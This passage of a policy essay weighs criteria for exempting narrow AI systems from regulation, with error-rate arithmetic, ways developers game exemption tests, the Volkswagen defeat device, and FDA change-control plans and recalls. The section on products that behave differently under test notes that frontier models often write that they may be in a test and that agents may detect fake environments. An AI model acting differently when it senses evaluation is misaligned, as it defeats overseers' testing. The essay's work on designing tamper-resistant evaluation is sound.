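The three candidates are easier to judge alongside two more models, both invented. The first is a molecule-design model with ten million parameters. It was trained on 50 billion tokens describing chemical structures, which took about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and its developer has published the parameters. The second is a general-purpose frontier model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and tests have shown that it can help with serious cyberattacks.

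Training the collision network would take only about 10^15 FLOP, even with ten billion examples. Training the chatbot, with a billion parameters and two trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The predictability column assumes that the criterion includes a certified domain and a severity limit.

| Model | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Predictability criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
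| Collision network | Exempt | Exempt, since it can only give five pieces of advice | Exempt if proofs and simulations cover the whole encounter |
| Sepsis alarm | Exempt | Exempt, since it can only choose a risk category | Possibly exempt, hospital by hospital, if staff can catch its misses |
| Chatbot | Exempt | Probably exempt after cheap tests | Exempt with 200 approved replies, refused with free text |
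| Molecule-design model | Exempt | Regulated only if the tests include designing toxic molecules | Refused because of the severity limit |
| Frontier model | Regulated in the EU, below California's line | Regulated | Refused, since nobody can test everything it might be asked |

A compute threshold separates the frontier model from the other four but can't distinguish among those four. It treats the collision network the same as the molecule-design model, though a malicious user would want only the latter. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. They also stress that most AI rules should not depend on compute. The collision network would still need approval from an aviation authority, whichever criterion an AI law used.

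The two versions of the chatbot differ only in the predictability column, and that difference matters to customers. But only the severity limit keeps the molecule-design model from being exempted, so someone still has to ask its developer what the worst use of the model would be.

A system built on the frontier model might qualify for an exemption even if the model itself is refused one and remains regulated. For example, a company could use the model to sort invoices into ten folders, with ordinary code blocking any other output.

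### Counting the errors

Any of these criteria will misclassify some models, and how many depends on which models apply as well as on the test. If 1% of 10,000 applicants are unsafe, a test that passes 5% of unsafe models and fails 10% of safe ones will wrongly pass 5 models and wrongly fail 990.

| | Exempted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Safe models | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
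| Total | 8,915 | 1,085 | 10,000 |

About 1 exempted model in 1,800 is unsafe, but 91% of the refused models are safe, so most firms that complain about a refusal will be right. If 10% of applicants were unsafe, the same test would exempt 50 unsafe models, about 1 in 160 of those exempted. To work out what share of its exempted models are unsafe, a regulator therefore needs both the test's error rates and an estimate of how many unsafe models apply.

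Whether the test is worth using depends on the cost of each mistake. Let c be the cost of regulating a safe model needlessly and H the harm from exempting an unsafe one, and assume that regulation would have prevented that harm:

- Regulating everyone costs 9,900c.
- Exempting everyone costs 100H.
- Using the test costs 990c + 5H.

The test is cheaper than either exempting or regulating every applicant if H is between about 10 and 1,782 times c. If duties cost £50,000 per model, that means harms between about £520,000 and £89 million. Exempting every applicant is cheapest below that range, and exempting none is cheapest above it.

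A test that suits shop chatbots can therefore be wrong for aircraft. For the same reason, the criterion itself should include a severity limit. If one of the five unsafe models could cause a disaster, the average cost of a false exemption would rise above the range, and the savings from thousands of correct exemptions would no longer make up for it.

### Combined designs

An obvious way to combine the two approaches is to use compute as a filter and let narrow systems above the threshold apply for a predictability exemption. Small firms would have nothing to do and the regulator would receive few applications, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave almost nobody to exempt, because narrow systems rarely come near it. The collision network would need more than ten billion times as much training compute to reach it. The design is useful only if the threshold is much lower, or for a narrow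 product built on a very large model.

A predictability exemption would matter more in a law based on use, such as the EU's list of high-risk systems. That list covers small models as well as large ones, and its existing exemption for narrow tasks doesn't require a measured error rate. Adding a limit on that rate would let a reliable document sorter leave the high-risk category while keeping an unreliable one in it. However, small providers, who now assess themselves on paper, would have to run tests. A drafter could reduce this burden by requiring the test only where a mistake would affect a decision about a person.

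For general-purpose models, the most workable approach is still the one Heim and Koessler recommend, which filters models by compute and then uses capability evaluations to decide which safeguards the developer needs. Only a handful of firms would have to run the expensive tests. The compute threshold must be low enough to catch efficient models, which after Kaplan's disclosure probably means the EU's figure or lower. This approach also doesn't cover the molecule-design model, so it needs a short list of hazardous abilities that bring a model of any size under the rule. A developer could answer questions about such a list in an afternoon, but someone has to think of each hazard beforehand.

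Regulation could instead start with a company-based rule that covers every model from the largest developers and lets them apply for exemptions for individual narrow products. This would cover models used only inside the company, which a test at release misses. The richest firms could easily afford to seek exemptions, so the regulator should charge them for the cost of checking.

When a rule uses two tests, the word that joins them matters a great deal. Suppose a second test wrongly passes 20% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Out of the same 10,000 applicants:

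| To qualify, a model must pass | Unsafe models exempted | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| The first test only | 5 | 990 |
| Both tests | 1 | 1,881 |
| Either test | 24 | 99 |

Requiring both tests gives the public more protection, but how much more depends on whether they miss different unsafe models. If the five unsafe models that pass the first test also tend to pass the second, all five could still pass both. A capability test and a predictability test measure different things, so they are a better pair than two sets of similar questions.

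An exemption can also cover only some duties. The developer of a model with strong evidence of predictable behaviour could skip repeated outside evaluations of the model's reliability but still have to report accidents, keep records and protect its parameters. This would save the developer less than a full exemption, but the regulator would still receive the reports that reveal when an exemption was granted wrongly, and could withdraw it before the same failure happened many more times. That is probably a good trade for a first version of the rule, when nobody yet knows the test's true error rates.

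## Preventing gaming and keeping an exemption valid

A firm that saves money by passing a test has a reason to make the test easy. Its certificate can then be misleading about the model even when the reported test result is accurate. The table lists five ways this can happen, most of which don't require dishonesty.

| Method | Warning sign | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| An easy mix of test cases | Hard cases are rarer in the test than in records of real use | Set the mix from those records and report hard cases separately |
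| A declared task narrower than the real use | Many real requests fall outside the certified domain | Compare a random sample of real requests, and the advertising, with the filing |
| Heavy abstention | Few errors, but staff handle a large share of cases | Report the share of cases answered beside the error rate, and cap abstention |
| Training on the published test | The score drops on new questions of the same kind | Keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly |
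| Choosing the best of many trials | Gaps in the record of earlier versions and tests | Register each trial before it starts and demand more of each one |

### Easy cases, narrow tasks and abstention

Suppose a model fails 0.1% of easy cases and 9.1% of hard ones. If 10% of cases in real use are hard, it fails 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1% of the time. On a test where only 1% of cases are hard, it fails about 0.19% of the time. If the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 200, the rule would require 919 tests without a failure. The model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on the real mix, but about a 1 in 6 chance on the easier mix. A developer could produce the easier mix by discarding incomplete records, if those tend to come from hard cases.

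If the developer reports the two failure rates separately, anyone can calculate the overall rate for a different mix of cases. In this example, the overall rate is 0.1% + 9% × h, where h is the share of hard cases. The model meets the limit only while h stays below about 4.4%, and the certificate could make that a condition. The test also needs enough hard cases to measure how often the model fails them. The easy test above would contain about nine, and the model would have a 42% chance of getting them all right.

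A narrow declared task has a similar effect. The shop's chatbot might be certified for delivery questions but appear on the website under the words "Ask us anything". The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems already treat marketing as evidence of a system's intended purpose, and the rules for an exemption could do the same.

Abstention is harder to judge, because handing a difficult case to a person is often the right thing to do. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system should be credited with a success when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case on. That is a sensible engineering aim, but a developer could exploit it to reach a pass mark. Suppose a chatbot would answer 50 of 1,000 questions wrongly. If it passes 400 questions to staff, including 45 of those 50, and each handover counts as a success, its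 error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. If it handed over every question, it would get a perfect score.

### Published tests and hidden trials

The best evidence on the last two methods comes from leaderboards, which rank AI models by score. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but they also demonstrated the problem by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was due to chance, and a company that published only the higher score would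 have gained four places.

Singh and colleagues also measured the benefit of training on the site's own data. When they raised that data's share of the fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied a different leaderboard and examined 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable, even before accounting for hidden trials. A regulator should therefore not accept a leaderboard position as evidence for an exemption.

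Repeated attempts would also weaken an exemption test. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row. If its developer tries 27 times with new cases and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 24%. To bring that chance back to 1%, the rule would have to require 7,898 tests without a failure at each attempt. This correction is stricter than necessary if the attempts are similar, such as when the developer runs slightly different versions on the same cases. In one set of calculations by Yang and Chen, 27 related versions needed the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. But a regulator can't apply any correction unless it knows how many attempts there were, so the developer has to register each one.

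Keeping the test secret prevents a developer from training on it, but repeated use can reveal the answers. If the test has 500 yes-or-no questions and the regulator reports the exact score each time, a developer who changes one answer per submission can work out the whole answer key in at most 501 submissions. The regulator should report only whether the model passed each part of the test, limit the number of attempts and retire questions after use.

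### Products that behave differently under test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the car's speed, steering wheel position and air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

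The official test followed a fixed, published routine, which made it easy to recognise. Recent frontier models often write that they may be in a test, so a good result may show only how a model behaves when it detects signs of testing.

The remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. This is easy for the collision network, since nothing in five numbers from a real encounter shows that they are part of a test. Testers can give the sepsis alarm old patient records in the usual format, as long as the dates don't reveal that the records are old. They can pose as customers of the chatbot, and graders can also check a random sample of its real conversations afterwards. Agents are the hardest to test this way, because an agent that explores its surroundings may detect that a payment system is fake.

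### Who should do the testing

Self-assessment can find faults if the developer wants to find them. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt a model that reads emotions from faces for an art installation, then assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first assessment showed that the data included too little information on people's race and age to check for fairness. Technical testing exposed further problems, including uneven performance, and the team fixed them. However, they had time to assess only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. That is harmless in a research project, but a company seeking an exemption could choose the two dimensions where it expected to do best.

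Hiring an outside tester doesn't solve this if the tester depends on the company for work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of the repeat measurements. Car regulators drew a similar lesson from the Volkswagen case, and since 2017 the EU has required emissions tests on the road as well as in the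 laboratory.

Liability is a limited safeguard because a penalty deters a company only as far as the company expects to be caught. Fines, refunds and settlements cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but only after it had spent years selling cars rigged to pass emissions tests. For small harms, suing is rarely worth the trouble. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot giving a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, but awarded only about C$800. A person whose loan application a model wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake.

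Liability can also discourage honesty. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, while a competitor that says little avoids that risk. They argue for independent certification, partly because buyers can't tell careful firms from those that only use the same language. A drafter could protect developers who report faults promptly and increase the penalty for those who conceal them.

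This evidence favours sealed test cases, unannounced re-tests, and testers assigned by the regulator and paid from a common fund. Using all of these measures would cost too much for a chatbot whose worst error is misstating a delivery date. Self-assessment is adequate there, provided the regulator checks a random sample of firms and the penalty for a false filing far exceeds the savings from the exemption.

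### How a valid certificate goes out of date

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but AI products often change. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about a system applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so a change to the model, its prompt, its tools or the way people use it requires retesting whatever is affected.

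An inspector with access to a model's file can check whether the model has been updated since it passed by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with the original. The hash changes if even one parameter does. A shop that rents a model over the internet can't see whether the supplier has replaced it, so the supplier would have to promise a fixed version and let an auditor check. A fine-tuned model needs a full re-test, because fine-tuning can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new training data.

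Open weights make an exemption hard to withdraw, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download, alter and keep them, and no regulator can recall the copies. An exemption for an open model should therefore cover only named operators running an unaltered copy. It should also account for the worst use of an altered copy, as the severity limit does for the molecule-design model.

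New tools can make the same mistake more costly without changing the model, as when a shop first lets its chatbot issue refunds.

Drift, a gradual change in a model's inputs or surroundings, is easy to miss because no single event marks it. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline because it isn't a reportable event.

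### Approving changes in advance

If every improvement needed a new application, developers might leave faults in place to protect their exemptions. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports a similar effect in Europe, where the burden of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell AI devices that never change.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer have future changes approved together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

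- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often changes will happen, and whether they will apply to every device or only to some sites.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass marks beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

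For the sepsis alarm, the first part might allow the developer to retrain it yearly on new patients and add one new brand of blood analyser. The second might require a test on 1,000 new sepsis patients from hospitals outside the training data, with an upper limit of 1 in 10 on the miss rate. The third might address the risk that retraining improves the alarm's average performance but makes it worse for patients with weak immune systems, and set a separate limit for them.

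The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan could not turn the sepsis alarm into a test for heart attacks. If an update misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and the FDA can seize devices or go to court over a breach.

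A plan also has to prevent small losses in performance from adding up over successive updates. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, avoided this when it updated the product under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients it had not seen in training. The maker also checked that the new version was no worse than the earlier one for particular groups of patients.

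The FDA accepts an update plan only as part of an application that it actively rules on. If developers granted themselves the exemption, nobody would approve the plan, so a rule that allows planned updates needs at least one review by the regulator.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* studied 34 devices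 with plans and found that the FDA's database conflicted with its summaries of individual devices for nine of them.

None of those 34 public summaries described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals and patients can't check. These studies count and describe plans, so they don't show whether devices updated this way are safer than others.

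EU law has a similar but less detailed mechanism. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first one. The Act doesn't specify how precise that definition must be. Defining changes in advance also suits general-purpose models poorly, because their developers can rarely say what the next version will do differently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA, in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, suggested that manufacturers could rerun the benchmarks on a modified device.

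### Recalls of approved AI devices

Recalls give a rough idea of how often regulators approve products too readily. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

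In the same data, the risk of a first recall fell over time. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, about 1.6% in each of the next two years, and about 0.9% in each of the two after that. Re-tests should therefore be most frequent at the start.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used an earlier cut-off date and counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of approval. Among devices with no clinical performance study, 7.8% were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues likewise found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. But the link in Ren and colleagues' data was weaker after they adjusted for other differences between devices, and it could be due to chance. Neither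 study can show that a clinical trial would have prevented any particular recall.

The risk appears lower for standalone software. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 2.1% of standalone software products, compared with 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware. The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices concerned how people used them. A test of the model alone would probably miss many such problems.

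Recalls undercount failures. Lee and colleagues could not include software fixes that manufacturers released without calling them recalls, and slow drift may never lead to a recall. The FDA had also reviewed all these devices, so the figures are weak evidence of how often devices exempt from review would fail.

### A model procedure

The following proposed procedure combines these precedents. The time limits and numbers are illustrations, and a regulator would adjust them to the severity of the harm.

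1. **Filing.** The developer files the model's hash, its prompts and tools, the certified domain, the worst plausible harm, and a failure limit for each group of users or cases. It also files the expected mix of easy and hard cases with records to support it, a list of all earlier trials, and a plan for future changes.
2. **Testing.** The regulator assigns a tester at random and pays for the work from a fund to which all applicants contribute. The tester uses sealed cases and, where possible, a sample of real ones. If the regulator misses its deadline, the model stays under the ordinary rules.
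3. **A limited term.** The exemption lasts two years, with re-tests at six and twelve months and at least one more at a random date. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar for medical devices, a clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.
4. **Monitoring.** The operator, such as the hospital or shop, keeps records of cases, abstentions and complaints, because it sees results that the developer doesn't. The developer combines the records from all operators. An independent grader checks a random sample every month, and the regulator audits the grader.
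5. **Incident reports.** Exempt developers and operators must still report serious harm.

The size of the monthly sample affects how quickly the grader notices a decline. Suppose the chatbot normally gets 1% of answers wrong and the grader checks 500 a month. If 11 or more errors trigger a re-test, chance alone will trigger a re-test about once every six years. If the true error rate doubles to 2%, the grader has a 42% chance of noticing in the first month and about an 80% chance within three. A shop that can't accept three months of extra mistakes needs a larger sample.

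| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A change to the website that doesn't affect the model, prompt, tools or users | The developer records it |
| A change listed in the approved plan | The developer runs the plan's tests, then tells the regulator and operators before release |
| Any other change to the model, prompt or tools | The new version has no exemption until it passes a full test |
| A new hospital, customer group or language | The exemption doesn't extend there until the model passes a local test |
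| More hard, unfamiliar or abstained cases than the filing allows | Re-test within 30 days on the new mix |
| Monthly errors above the trigger | Re-test within 30 days, with tighter monitoring until then |
| Serious harm, a missing report or signs of concealment | Immediate suspension |

Suspending an exemption restores the duties it had lifted but need not take the product off the market. Switching off a sepsis alarm overnight, for example, could harm patients if nurses have come to rely on it. The hospital could go back to the last version that passed, or keep the alarm running while staff check every patient it covers. If the alarm itself is the danger, the regulator should use its ordinary powers to take the alarm out of use.

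The developer then has 90 days to find the cause and pass a new sealed test. If it fails or misses the deadline, the regulator withdraws the exemption and tells every operator. The regulator should withdraw the exemption immediately if the developer hid earlier trials or secretly changed the model, and refuse new applications from that developer for a fixed period. The developer should be able to appeal, but the duties should apply during the appeal, or a firm could keep an unsafe exemption just by appealing.
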